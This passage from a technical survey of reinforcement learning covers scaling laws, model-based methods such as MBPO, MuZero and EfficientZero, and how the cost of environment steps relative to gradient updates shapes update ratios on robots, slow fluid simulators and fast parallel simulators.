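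The best network size grew as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax. Because D = C/M, the best number of environment steps grew as C^0.56 and C^0.57. With ten times as much computation, an agent should therefore have a network about 2.7 times as large and train on about 3.7 times as many steps. Although the exponents are almost the same in both games, a team would have to measure the best size for each environment. Under the law, the best network at 10^18 operations uses about 18 times as much computation per step in Starpilot as in Craftax.

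These budgets include only arithmetic and exclude environment steps. If each step also adds δ to the total, the best network for a given performance is larger, because larger networks reach that performance in fewer steps.

To test the law, the team fitted it to budgets up to 10^17 operations and predicted the best network size at 10^18. The prediction was 31% too high in Starpilot and 3% too high in Craftax, but neither error reduced performance much. The team then trained one network size in each game with 10^19 operations. In Craftax, the agent scored 54.0%, more than double the previous best published result of 20.6%, but it took 135 billion environment steps, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent. The record is therefore not a gain in sample efficiency, but it shows how well a simple algorithm can perform when steps are easy to collect and the network has the right size. In both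 games, the agents' Elo scores were about 80 points below the prediction, or about 11 percentage points in win rate.

The closest precursor is *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023). They noticed that average return does not rise smoothly with computation, which makes it hard to predict. They replaced it with intrinsic performance, the least computation needed to train an equally good agent. For example, if matching an agent takes at least 10^15 operations, its intrinsic performance is 10^15. Researchers can use this measure to decide how to divide computation between network size and environment steps. They cannot use it to predict how well an agent trained with a larger computation budget will perform, because the best agent for any budget has an intrinsic performance equal to that budget by definition. The Google DeepMind team used Elo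 scores to make such predictions.

The team also found a range of budgets in Craftax where the usual relationship between computation and network size reversed. The larger of two networks did better with 10^14 and 10^15 operations, but the smaller one did better with 3 × 10^14.

The team attributes this to the agents replacing one skill with another. On most levels of Craftax, a player must defeat at least eight enemies to open the way to the next level. On the first level, the way down to the dungeon is always open, but a mountain surrounds it. Fighting is easier to learn, so the agents learned it first. Records of their in-game achievements show that agents of both sizes rarely entered the dungeon with budgets up to 10^14 operations. At 3 × 10^14, they had learned to enter it and had largely stopped fighting, although fighting still earned rewards. An agent that gives up one skill for another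 can reuse the same part of its network, so a larger network offers little advantage. The smaller network also trains on more steps for the same computation.

This explanation is a conjecture, although the records of achievements support it. The team connects the reversal to ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. The effect depends on the game's rules and the learning algorithm, so another algorithm might not show it. The team argues that some environments may have no scaling law. Even in Craftax, where the law made accurate predictions at larger budgets, someone who stopped measuring at 3 × 10^14 operations would have concluded that the network should shrink as the budget grows.

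## Practising on a learned model of the environment

An agent can use computation to produce synthetic samples, as well as to learn more from existing samples through extra updates and larger networks. It trains a model to predict the reward and next state that follow an action, then practises on the predictions, as Sutton's Dyna did in a maze. The synthetic samples require no environment steps, but they contain no new facts about the environment. They help only if the model generalises well, for example by giving a reasonable prediction for an action that the agent has never tried in a given state.

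### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, combined Dyna's loop with neural networks and SAC. Their algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), works as follows:

1. Every 1,000 environment steps, the agent fits seven model networks to its real samples. Each network predicts an average and a spread for the next state and reward, so it can represent randomness in the environment.
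2. The agent takes one real action and stores the sample.
3. It draws 400 states from the real buffer and starts a rollout of k steps from each. At every step, the current policy picks an action, and one of the seven networks, chosen at random, predicts the outcome. These synthetic samples go into a separate buffer.
4. SAC makes 20 to 40 updates on synthetic samples, and the agent returns to step 2.

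On Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 environment steps as SAC did after 3 million. It learned Hopper in the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time experience, and Walker2d in 40 minutes.

These savings took a lot of computation. In 300,000 real steps, MBPO makes 6 to 12 million updates to the agent, compared with 3 million for SAC over its longer run. On Ant, it also starts 120 million rollouts, which can total 2.4 billion predicted steps, or about 8,000 for each real step. Training the seven networks takes further computation.

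Janner and colleagues checked whether the model mattered by running SAC on Hopper with the same number of updates per step but no synthetic samples. The extra updates sped up learning only slightly. REDQ later achieved a similar reduction in environment steps with real samples alone, so a model is not the only remedy for SAC's problems at high ratios of updates to steps.

### Model error and rollout length

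In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors accumulate. If a model adds 1 mm of error to the position of a robot's foot at each step, and the robot's dynamics enlarge any existing error by 10% per step, the predicted position is off by 1 mm after one step, 6 mm after 5, 32 mm after 15 and 98 mm after 25. The policy can also learn to exploit the model's errors by choosing actions whose reward the model overestimates.

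MBPO can keep its rollouts short because it can start them from any real state in the buffer. The benchmark episodes last 1,000 steps, so rollouts that always started at the beginning of an episode would need hundreds of accurate predictions to reach the later states.

Short rollouts have a drawback, because older policies chose the states they start from. As *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) explains, a longer rollout moves the synthetic samples closer to what the current policy would experience. Janner and colleagues expressed this trade-off as a lower bound on the policy's real return, which simplifies to

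real return ≥ return with k-step rollouts − 2r_max/(1 − γ) · [γ^k · ε_π/(1 − γ) + k · ε_m]

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_π measures how much the current policy differs from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error per step under the current policy. Both measures run from 0 to 1. Lengthening the rollouts from k to k + 1 steps shrinks the policy term by γ^k · ε_π and adds ε_m to the model term. The extra step therefore improves the bound as long as

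γ^k · ε_π > ε_m

With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.10, the best rollout length is 69 steps if ε_m is 0.05, but only 11 if it is 0.09. If ε_m is 0.11, the agent should not use the model at all. The bound is useful only for showing whether the best length rises or falls as the errors change. If rewards are at most 1, no policy can earn a discounted return above 100, yet in the 69-step case the bound allows the real return to be almost 1,700 below the predicted one.

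An earlier version of the bound never justified using the model. It added 2ε_π to the model's error under the old policy as a worst-case allowance for the change of policy, so the assumed error always exceeded ε_π. Janner and colleagues then measured how the error grew as the policy changed and found that it grew more slowly for models trained on more data. This supported using those models for short rollouts.

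In the experiments, very short rollouts provided much of the benefit. The best schedule on Hopper kept the rollout length k at 1 for the first 20,000 environment steps and then raised it steadily to 15 by step 100,000, but keeping k at 1 throughout worked nearly as well. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, although training on them gave worse results. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* replaces the fixed schedule with rollouts that adapt to an estimate of where the model is reliable.

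### The replay buffer as a model

A one-step rollout from a stored state is much like replay. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) argue in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* that a replay buffer is already a limited kind of model. It is non-parametric, meaning it keeps the data instead of fitting parameters to them. Given a recorded state and action, it returns the recorded outcome. A learned model that reproduced every recorded outcome would generate the same samples as replay, and a less accurate model should not do better. Reading a sample from memory also takes much less computation than predicting one.

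They tested this argument against SimPLe, an agent that learns Atari games entirely inside a learned video model. SimPLe had appeared far more sample-efficient than Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, but Rainbow's usual settings were meant for runs of 50 million steps. Van Hasselt and colleagues made three changes to Rainbow:

- It trained on a batch after every step instead of every fourth step.
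- Its targets added up 20 real rewards instead of 3.
- It started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000.

Over 26 games, the tuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's final median score after 70,000 environment steps, compared with SimPLe's 102,400. By 100,000 steps, Rainbow's score was about 25% higher than SimPLe's. Rainbow trained on 3.2 million replayed samples, while SimPLe trained on 15.2 million generated ones, each of which required a pass through a large network.

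Learned models can also make TD learning unstable. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that with a linear value function, uniform replay of whole episodes is stable when the agent is evaluating the behaviour recorded in the buffer. Under the same conditions, learning from a model's predictions at the stored states can diverge. The model may predict next states that rarely or never appear in the buffer, so the agent uses their values in its targets but rarely or never corrects them directly. The earlier example had the same problem, since raising one value also raised its own target.

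This argument applies to models that only generate samples from stored states for an otherwise model-free agent. Unlike a buffer, a learned model can also predict the results of actions the agent never took, and it can plan forward from the current state even if that exact state has never occurred. In a small maze with four rooms, agents that searched further ahead before acting needed fewer steps to complete 100 episodes. A wrong prediction does less harm when the agent plans forward this way. If the model predicts a shortcut that does not exist, the agent tries it, and the real outcome corrects the model.

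Van Hasselt and colleagues also suggest planning backwards, by predicting which state and action could have led to a real state. If the model is wrong, the agent updates the value of an imaginary state instead of a real one. In the maze, agents that planned backwards learned faster than those that used forward predictions to update values, although replay did slightly better late in training.

### Predicting the current policy's actions

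MBPO only partly fits van Hasselt and colleagues' argument, because it starts from stored states but takes new actions. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) tested whether such actions were the source of the benefit. They trained TD3, an algorithm similar to SAC, on a task in which a simulated dog walks, and set aside 5% of the samples. They also returned the simulator to each held-out state, took the current policy's preferred action, and recorded the actual outcome.

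The value network's error was larger on the held-out samples than on the training samples, and largest on the current policy's own actions. TD learning uses the value estimates for these actions in its targets. Overestimation also grew with σ, even though the network had normalisation and the agent used the lower of two value estimates.

MAD-TD replaces 5% of each batch (about 26 of 512 samples) with synthetic samples. Each synthetic sample keeps a stored state but uses the current policy's action, and the learned model predicts the reward and next state. By default, MAD-TD updates the policy and value networks eight times per environment step. It updates the model only once per step, which made learning much more stable.

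On the dog tasks, agents without synthetic samples stagnated or got worse as σ rose, while those with the 5% share improved or stayed level. Two further tests support the explanation that the benefit came from predictions for untried actions chosen by the current policy. When the synthetic samples used random actions instead, performance fell to about the level of agents without synthetic samples. SynthER, a method that enlarges the buffer with generated samples resembling the stored ones, failed on most of the difficult tasks, and its value estimates diverged. More data of the same kind therefore did not help, as van Hasselt and colleagues' argument would predict.

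MAD-TD roughly matched or outperformed BRO and TD-MPC2, a strong model-based agent, on the humanoid and dog tasks. Resets barely improved it, whereas BRO performed poorly without them. Learning was stable at high ratios, but extra updates did not save many more steps. Raising σ from 8 to 16 didn't help on most tasks, with dog-run the main exception. Using a much larger share of synthetic samples made the agent worse, probably because the policy began to exploit errors in the model.

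MAD-TD also did worse than BRO in some simple environments, and it learned more slowly on manipulation tasks with rare rewards, where accurate values are of little use until the agent has found a reward.

### Searching again from stored states

MuZero, an agent from DeepMind, plans before acting by running a Monte Carlo tree search with its model. The model works on a compact hidden state that the agent computes from its observations, so it does not have to predict images. Each simulation follows promising actions through a tree of possible futures, uses the model to add one new state, estimates that state's value, and passes the estimate back up the tree. Better actions receive more visits. Each action's share of the visits becomes the policy network's training target, because these shares usually form a better policy than the network's own output.

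*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) applied the same search to old samples. Its Reanalyse algorithm takes a stored observation, searches from it with the latest network, and uses the results as new targets. These are usually better than the old targets because the network has improved since the agent collected the sample. Ordinary TD learning also recomputes its target on every visit, but it follows only the recorded action, while a search compares several actions and looks further ahead.

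They varied the share of targets that came from stored data while holding the total number of updates and searches constant. The results cover 57 Atari games, with scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%:

| Frames played | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1,332% | 4,094% |
| 200 million | 1,006% | 2,856% |
| 20 million | 127% | 451% |

With 20 million frames, 99.5% of the targets came from stored data. The first tenfold cut in frames lowered the median score by about a quarter, and the second lowered it by 87%. Repeated searches could therefore replace much of the interaction at first, but far less once data became scarce.

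Reanalyse can also learn without any new interaction. Trained on data that DQN agents collected in 46 Atari games, it matched or outperformed those agents in 44. The search may not need so much computation, however. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) replaced the tree search with a one-step prediction and reached a score of 150% on similar data in one hour, while the original method took 17.8 hours on the same hardware.

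### EfficientZero on two hours of play

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adapts MuZero to Atari 100k, which allows only 100,000 environment steps. MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and search results, which provide too little information when samples are scarce. The adapted agent, EfficientZero, therefore adds a consistency loss, which trains the model to predict the hidden state that the agent computes from the real next observation. The model also predicts the total reward over several steps, because it is hard to predict exactly when, for example, a player will lose a point.

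EfficientZero's third change deals with stale samples. MuZero's value targets add up five recorded rewards, although the current policy might have acted differently. EfficientZero uses one fewer recorded reward for every 30,000 training steps since the sample was collected, down to a minimum of one, and estimates the rest of the return with a new search.

Their scores for several agents after 100,000 steps show how much each use of a model contributed:

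| Agent | Use of a learned model | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | Generates the training samples | 14% | 44% |
| Rainbow, tuned for few samples | None | 20% | 26% |
| SPR | Predicts features as an extra training task | 42% | 70% |
| MuZero | Search | 23% | 56% |
| EfficientZero without the consistency loss | Search | 34% | 88% |
| EfficientZero | Search, with the consistency loss | 109% | 194% |

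The tuned Rainbow in this table comes from another research team, but its median supports van Hasselt and colleagues' result. SimPLe has the higher mean, so the comparison depends partly on how the games are averaged. Search alone gave model-based methods little advantage, since MuZero's median was barely above the tuned Rainbow's. Search became much more effective once the model was better trained. EfficientZero outperformed the human player in 14 of the 26 games, though its result rests on only three training runs per game.

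DQN has a similar median score, 96%, after 200 million frames, 500 times as much data. EfficientZero took seven hours on four graphics processors to learn from two hours of play. It makes only 120,000 updates, so σ is 1.2, but σ doesn't count searches. Each search runs 50 simulations, and 99% of the policy targets come from new searches. Even with only one search per sample in each batch, these searches take about 1.5 billion model predictions, or 15,000 per environment step. Ye and colleagues identify them as the main bottleneck.

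This much computation is hard to justify for a fast Atari emulator, but some simulators are far slower. *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (Becktepe, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 53 seconds per step on an Nvidia A100 processor for simulating airflow around a three-dimensional wing section. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take about 61 days, and EfficientZero's 28 processor-hours would add little to the total.

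Search is not the only way to learn Atari games from two hours of play, since BBF later reached human-level scores without it.

### Learning inside a world model

The Dreamer agents also predict hidden states, but use them for practice instead of search. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), Dreamer trains a world model on replayed sequences to predict the next hidden state, the reward and whether the episode continues. The model also learns to reconstruct the input image, so that the hidden state keeps the image's information. The policy then acts inside the world model, starting from replayed states, and the policy and value networks learn only from these imagined sequences.

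Raising DreamerV3's training ratio, which is its reuse count, therefore adds computation in two ways, by training the world model more often and by producing more imagined experience. For example, if every replayed sample starts an imagined sequence of 15 steps, a ratio of 32 gives the policy and value networks 480 imagined samples for each real one, and a ratio of 64 gives them 960.

*Robust Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Regional Traffic Signal Control Under Demand Fluctuations* (2025), which used DreamerV3 to control traffic lights, summarises published results in which higher training ratios improve data efficiency, while larger models improve both data efficiency and final performance. This resembles the results for BRO, where network size had a stronger effect than σ.

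The training ratio also affects comparisons between agents. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* raised DreamerV3's ratio above its default so that both agents in its Atari experiments made the same number of updates. Otherwise, a difference in sample efficiency could have reflected a difference in the number of updates. Matching the updates does not equalize computation, because Dreamer also generates imagined sequences.

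In 2026, Song and colleagues set a new state of the art in continuous control without training on predicted samples. Their version of SimbaV2 uses self-predictive learning only to improve its encoder. The earlier experiments also suggest that learning to predict is useful in itself. Removing the consistency loss hurt EfficientZero more than removing either of its other two changes, and Voelcker and colleagues note that even their agents without synthetic samples benefited from the features learned with the model. Better features may therefore account for some of the environment steps that model-based agents save, and learning them takes far less computation than billions of predicted steps.

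## Costs and chosen ratios on robots and in simulators

Whether replacing environment steps with computation saves time or money depends on δ, the time or money a step takes relative to an update. δ can be a hundredth or less in a fast simulator, about a hundred on a robot, and tens of thousands in a simulator of turbulent air.

### Measuring the price of a step

In seconds, δ is the time that one environment step takes divided by the time that one gradient update takes:

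δ = t_step / t_update

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, timed the environment and learning separately. They measured environment time, including the physics simulation and replay buffer operations, for each task. They measured learning time on one representative task and reused it for similar tasks, because it depends mainly on the algorithm and its networks. Their learning time includes choosing actions, but for δ that time belongs with the environment step, because the policy chooses one action per step regardless of the number of updates.

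If a simulator runs many copies of a task at once, t_step is the time for one round of simulation divided by the number of copies. For example, if 1,024 copies advance together in 10 ms, t_step is about 0.01 ms. Graphics processors run in the background while the program continues, so a program that times them has to wait for them to finish before it reads the clock.

The time per update varies widely with hardware and software. DroQ's updates took up to 48 ms each on the older processor that Hiraoka and colleagues used, but at most 0.7 ms on a newer one, judging from Bhatt and colleagues' running times. For a robot that acts 20 times a second, this difference alone raises δ from about 1 to about 70.

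The next table uses the rule σ* = 2√δ from the earlier worked example and an assumed time of 1 ms per update. The fluid simulation is a two-dimensional flow past a cylinder that Becktepe and colleagues timed on an Nvidia A100 processor.

| Environment | Time per step | δ | σ* = 2√δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulation | 1.95 s | 1,950 | 88 |
| Robot, 10 steps a second | 100 ms | 100 | 20 |
| Robot, 20 steps a second | 50 ms | 50 | 14 |
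| Parallel simulator, 100,000 steps a second | 0.01 ms | 0.01 | 0.2 |

The constants behind the rule are invented, so the last column is only a rough guide. Ratios on real robots are fairly close to those in the column, but researchers use far fewer updates than it lists in both slow and fast simulators.

The rule also assumes that the agent acts and learns in turn. If one process runs the robot while another trains the networks, only the slower process determines the running time:

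- In turn: time = D · (t_step + σ · t_update)
- Overlapping: time = D · max(t_step, σ · t_update)

With overlap, extra updates take no additional time until σ reaches δ, because they fit into the time that the robot needs anyway. Above δ, the robot has to wait. If α is at most 1, as in all of Rybkin and colleagues' fits, the best ratio is therefore δ itself. With the invented curve from the earlier example, 50 ms per step and 1 ms per update, the running times are:

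| Arrangement | σ | Environment steps | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn | 1 | 500,000 | 7.1 hours |
| In turn | 14 | 129,000 | 2.3 hours |
| Overlapping | 14 | 129,000 | 1.8 hours |
| Overlapping | 50 | 108,000 | 1.5 hours |

The last row requires an agent that stays stable at 50 updates per step, and plain SAC does not. Overlapping simulation and learning also helps less when the two share a graphics processor, since they compete for it. Parallel Q-Learning still runs them as separate processes. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this shortens training but did not use it because it makes the software much more complex.

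δ can change when it is measured in dollars instead of time. On a single rented processor, every second costs the same, so δ stays the same. A robot, however, needs its own hardware and usually a person to supervise it. Suppose the robot and its operator cost $60 an hour and the processor costs $2 an hour. If the robot and operator wait while the agent learns, a second of learning costs as much as a second of acting, and δ is still 50. If the updates run after the session, on the processor alone, a 50 ms step costs 1,500 times as much as a 1 ms update, and the rule gives about 77 updates per step instead of 14.

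### Learning on real robots

In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), Smith, Kostrikov and Levine trained a four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes, entirely in the real world. They used DroQ, which normally makes 20 updates per environment step. At 20 steps a second, 20 minutes allows 24,000 steps and 480,000 updates. This ratio was practical on a moving robot only because updates had become so fast. The 480,000 updates would take more than six hours on Hiraoka and colleagues' older processor, but less than six minutes at the speed implied by Bhatt and colleagues' timings.

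The interaction time needed to train robot arms also fell. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) review the earlier systems in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*. QT-Opt (2018) learned to grasp objects from several weeks of data from seven robots. SERL (2024) learned to insert parts and to pick up and place objects from a few demonstrations and less than an hour of interaction. Its successor, HIL-SERL, learned more complex tasks, including some with two arms, by having a person help the agent explore. QT-Opt had to handle a wide variety of objects, so the drop from weeks to under an hour overstates the gain in efficiency.

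Ankile and colleagues trained a humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands. Their method, ResFiT, starts with a policy that imitates human demonstrations. They freeze this policy and train a second, smaller one that adds a correction to each action. The correction is easier to learn than a complete policy, and limiting its size keeps the robot close to behaviour that already works fairly well. They train the value networks with several methods described earlier, including layer normalisation and REDQ's random subset of value networks. Half of every batch comes from the demonstrations and half from the robot's experience.

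The first comparison, in simulation, was between ResFiT and an existing method that learns corrections with PPO. On a task in which two arms put the lid on a box, ResFiT needed 200,000 environment steps and PPO needed 40 million. The simulated robot acts 20 times a second. At that rate, a real robot running without pauses would take less than three hours with ResFiT and 23 days with PPO.

The team also varied the ratio in simulation. Learning was noticeably slower with half an update per step than with one or more. Four updates per step captured most of the benefit, and eight or more brought diminishing returns. Four is well below the 14 to 20 in the table, but ResFiT learns from camera images with an ensemble of value networks, so its updates probably take longer than 1 ms. On the real robot, the updates initially took longer than collecting the data, so δ must have been lower than σ, the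 ratio the team was using. For example, if an update took 12.5 ms and a step 50 ms, δ would be 4 and the rule would also give σ* = 4.

The team then separated acting from learning. After each attempt, one process loaded the latest data and updated the networks while the operator rearranged the objects and the robot began its next attempt. The results on the two real tasks were:

| Task | Attempts during training | Robot time | Success before | Success after |
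|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a woolly ball into a box | 134 | 15 minutes | 14% | 64% |
| Pass a package between hands and put it into a box | 343 | 76 minutes | 23% | 64% |

The team compared the policies from before and after training by running both from the same starting positions, with an evaluator who did not know which was which. This makes the improvement credible, but results on two tasks are weak evidence of how the method would do on others.

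Robot time leaves out much of the work. After every attempt, a person reset the scene and, unless time had run out, marked the result as a success or failure. If each reset took ten seconds, the resets would add 22 minutes to the 15 minutes of robot time for the first task, and 57 minutes to the 76 for the second. The average time per step would then be 2.5 times as long for the first task and 1.75 times as long for the second. People had also recorded about 1,000 demonstrations for the first task and 900 for the second before reinforcement learning began.

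Slow resets make extra updates more attractive, because the learner can run them during each pause. They also limit how much time computation can save, because a faster processor does not shorten the resets. Ankile and colleagues conclude that robots will not improve on their own at scale without automatic resets, success detection and safety systems. They also note that ResFiT stays close to the policy it starts from, so it is unlikely to discover a fundamentally different way to do the task.

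Another way to reduce robot time is to train in simulation first and continue on the robot. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, favour off-policy algorithms for this because the same algorithm can work in both places. PPO relies on thousands of simulated copies of the robot, which one real robot cannot replace. They cite As and colleagues (2026), who studied how best to move from simulation to learning on real robots and identified sample efficiency as a primary concern.

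### Slow simulators

Some simulators are slower than robots. In Becktepe and colleagues' fluid simulations, a step takes between 0.29 and 53 seconds, so a 1 ms update adds almost nothing to the running time. At $2 an hour, 100,000 steps of the wing-section simulation mentioned earlier would cost about $2,900 in processor time. Making 20 such updates per step would add about $1.

Becktepe and colleagues did not use this opportunity in their experiments. They ran SAC and PPO with the default settings of the Stable-Baselines3 library, which give SAC one update per step. The two algorithms took about the same time to train in most environments, and SAC outperformed PPO at every level of difficulty when a single agent controlled the flow. Twenty updates per step would have lengthened training on the cylinder task by about 1%. It is unknown whether they would also have reduced the number of steps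 needed, because most work on σ uses simulated robots, and learning curves may differ for turbulent flows.

A slow simulator can still produce samples quickly if each step yields many of them. In one of the channel-flow tasks, 1,024 small actuators along the walls push fluid in or out, and each acts as a separate agent with the same policy. A simulation step takes 0.33 seconds but yields 1,024 samples, or one every 0.3 ms. If an update takes 1 ms, δ is about 0.3 per sample, compared with 330 if each step yielded only one sample. In such multi-agent tasks, SAC and PPO performed about equally well overall. Becktepe and colleagues think the larger number of samples helped PPO and so reduced SAC's usual advantage.

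The simulators also offer another way to trade computation for environment steps. They are differentiable, so they can calculate how a small change in an action would change the reward. Differentiable predictive control (DPC) uses this gradient to improve the policy directly, without a value network. On the easy version of a cylinder task with jets, DPC learned roughly ten times faster than PPO and a hundred times faster than SAC. It reduced drag by 7.2%, compared with about 8% for SAC. Calculating the gradient requires a backward pass through the simulation, so training for the same number of steps takes 1.5 to 2 times as long. But on a more turbulent heat-transfer task, DPC only matched SAC, and its performance deteriorated with longer training.

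Training in a simpler simulation can save time without extra updates, because each step runs faster. A step of the cylinder task with jets takes 2 seconds in two dimensions and 9.5 in three. On the easy and hard versions of the task, policies trained in two dimensions reduced drag in three dimensions more than policies trained in three did. On the medium version, they were slightly worse than the best. Agents trained in a small channel also did much better in a large one than agents trained in the large one from the start.

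### Fast parallel simulators

At the other extreme, some simulators run thousands of copies of a robot on one graphics processor. PPO became the standard algorithm for them because it is stable and easy to tune, and because discarding samples matters little when new ones are so quick to generate. Several teams have since tried to train robots faster with off-policy agents.

FastTD3, from Seo and colleagues, is a version of TD3 that trains on batches of 32,768 samples. It makes two, four or eight updates after each round of simulation, which advances between 128 and 4,096 copies of the environment. Its σ is therefore between about 0.0005 and 0.06. On one A100 processor, it solved a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours, whereas the best earlier algorithms had failed on many of the benchmark's tasks after 48 hours. It also learned humanoid walking faster than PPO, especially on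 rough ground. Its networks had no normalisation, and Seo and colleagues suggest that the low ratios reduced the risk of early overfitting. Making more updates per round tended to reduce the number of environment steps needed but lengthened training time.

Later that year, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained two models of humanoid robot to walk in simulation on a single RTX 4090 GPU (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, 2025). They used FastTD3 and FastSAC, a similar version of SAC. The robots had to cope with rough ground, pushes, and random changes in their mass and in friction. Both algorithms trained the robots much faster than PPO, which performed poorly when the pushes were strong and frequent. The trained policies then controlled real robots.

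In these experiments, more updates per round usually made training faster. This result may differ from the one for FastTD3 because each simulator step took longer relative to an update. Rough ground slows the simulator, and the later work used batches of about 8,000 samples, a quarter of the earlier size, so each update took less time. Both changes raise δ, which raises the best ratio.

FlashSAC, by Kim and colleagues, takes the opposite approach. It uses six-layer networks with 2.5 million parameters and a buffer of 10 million samples, and makes only two updates per 1,024 environment steps. Strict limits on the size of weights, features and gradients keep the larger networks stable. In tests on robot hands and a humanoid, larger networks, larger batches and fewer updates per step each made training faster. Larger networks make each update slower, which lowers δ and favours a lower σ.

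Even so, FlashSAC makes about a hundred times fewer updates than the rule gives for δ = 0.01. One reason is that its batches hold 2,048 samples, eight times as many as REDQ's, so each update does more. Another is that, under the rule's invented constants, extra updates at σ = 1 could remove 80% of the data requirement. For any curve with α = 1, FlashSAC's ratio is the best choice at δ = 0.01 if further updates could save only about a sixth of the steps FlashSAC takes. This is plausible for a large network with large batches, but nobody has fitted such a curve for FlashSAC.

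### Running time compared with PPO

Kim and colleagues compared FlashSAC with PPO on 25 tasks in parallel simulators. FlashSAC trained for 50 million environment steps. PPO trained for 200 million and used about three times as much computation in total, so FlashSAC used about a third more computation per step. FlashSAC did slightly better than PPO on simpler tasks with grippers and four-legged robots. On robot hands and humanoids, it learned substantially faster and reached higher returns.

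They also trained policies in simulation for a real Unitree G1 humanoid. FlashSAC took about 20 minutes to learn stable walking on flat ground, compared with about 3 hours for PPO. For climbing stairs, FlashSAC took about 4 hours and PPO nearly 20. Some of the difference in training time may be due to the rewards, because the team used different reward weights for each algorithm to get stable behaviour. For example, PPO received a large penalty for falling, while FlashSAC received a small bonus for staying upright.

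Sabatini and colleagues tested SAC on seven legged robots, using rewards that others had designed for PPO. Standard SAC had trouble, so they changed how it explores at the start, how it treats episodes that run out of time, and how many real rewards enter its targets. With these changes, SAC matched PPO's returns on the four-legged robots and exceeded them on the two humanoids. SAC still took longer to train than PPO, and they argue that this gap will be hard to close.

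In this comparison of SAC and PPO, 8,192 simulated copies of a robot each take 24 steps per iteration, which yields 196,608 samples. SAC then makes 200 updates, while PPO makes 20. SAC's networks are also larger, and it has to train value networks and a policy separately. In a simulator this fast, the extra computation outweighs any steps that SAC saves.

The type of robot may partly explain why the results differ. FlashSAC also had little advantage on four-legged robots, which made up five of the seven in Sabatini and colleagues' study. The studies disagree more on humanoids, where the choice of reward could decide the result. When Seo and colleagues trained FastTD3 with a reward designed for PPO, the robot's arm movements were too abrupt for the policy to be used on real hardware. Stronger penalties fixed this, but with them PPO learned slowly and the robot it trained walked too slowly.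 A comparison of running times at equal return can therefore favour either algorithm, depending on which one the reward was designed for.

### Reuse at low ratios

With large enough batches, even agents with a very low σ use each sample several times:

| Set-up | σ | Batch size | Reuse count |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on legged robots, Sabatini and colleagues | 1/9,830 | 49,152 | 5 |
| SAC on legged robots, Sabatini and colleagues | 1/983 | 8,192 | 8 |
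| FlashSAC, parallel simulators | 1/512 | 2,048 | 4 |
| FastTD3, fewest updates per step | 1/2,048 | 32,768 | 16 |
| FastTD3, most updates per step | 1/16 | 32,768 | 2,048 |
| FlashSAC, one copy, camera images | 1/2 | 256 | 128 |
| FlashSAC, one copy, no images | 1 | 512 | 512 |

FlashSAC's list of settings gives its ratio in parallel simulators as 2/2,048 instead of 2/1,024, which would halve its reuse count to 2. For simulators that run only one copy, Kim and colleagues raised σ 512-fold and cut the batch size to a quarter, so FlashSAC uses each sample 128 times as often as in parallel simulators. The rule also calls for more reuse in this case, because samples arrive slowly.

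Large batches make very low ratios workable. At FastTD3's lowest ratio, with a batch size of 256, the agent would use each sample 0.125 times on average, and about 88% of samples would never enter a batch. With 32,768 samples per batch, the agent uses almost all of them.

PPO and FlashSAC reuse each sample a similar number of times, but at very different ages. PPO makes its five passes immediately, so no sample is more than 19 updates old when the agent uses it. FlashSAC spreads its uses over the sample's time in the buffer, which lasts about 19,500 updates. PPO could in principle correct for old samples by weighting them by how likely the current policy is to choose the same actions, but Kim and colleagues point out that these weights vary too much to be practical for robots with many joints.

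Too much old data can slow learning, even for an off-policy agent. FlashSAC improved as its buffer grew to 10 million samples, but it learned more slowly with a buffer of 50 million because it drew recent, better samples less often. With enough training time, the larger buffer could lead to slightly better final performance.

OpenAI's Dota 2 team measured the effect of sample reuse on a large on-policy run in 2019. Using each sample two or three times made learning about half as fast, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from learning to play competently. If an agent uses each sample twice but needs twice as many updates, the reuse doesn't reduce the number of environment steps. The limit depends on the task and the set-up, since PPO makes five passes over its data in Sabatini and colleagues' experiments and still learns well. OpenAI could avoid the problem by running enough copies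 of the game to supply fresh samples as fast as the learner used them.

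## Language models, where samples are made by computation

A language model learning to solve mathematics problems uses computation both to collect experience and to learn from it, whereas a robot needs time on the physical machine to collect experience. The model's state is the problem and the text written so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the environment only appends that token. When the answer is complete, a short program checks it and returns the reward. Generating a rollout, here one complete answer, therefore takes little besides processor time.

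The trade is now between generating new answers and training again on old ones, both of which use the same processors. The weight δ given to a step therefore becomes a ratio of two amounts of computation. Let g be the computation needed to generate a rollout divided by the computation needed to train on it once.

Agents that use tools must again wait for the environment, as when a coding agent runs its program. Tian, Su and colleagues note in *ReFlow* (2026) that such waits can take up most of the time a request needs. Suppose a rollout takes 40 seconds of generation, 40 seconds of tool use and 10 seconds of training. Then g is 8 if the processor sits idle during the tool calls, but stays at 4 if it works on other rollouts meanwhile.

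### From a group of answers to an update

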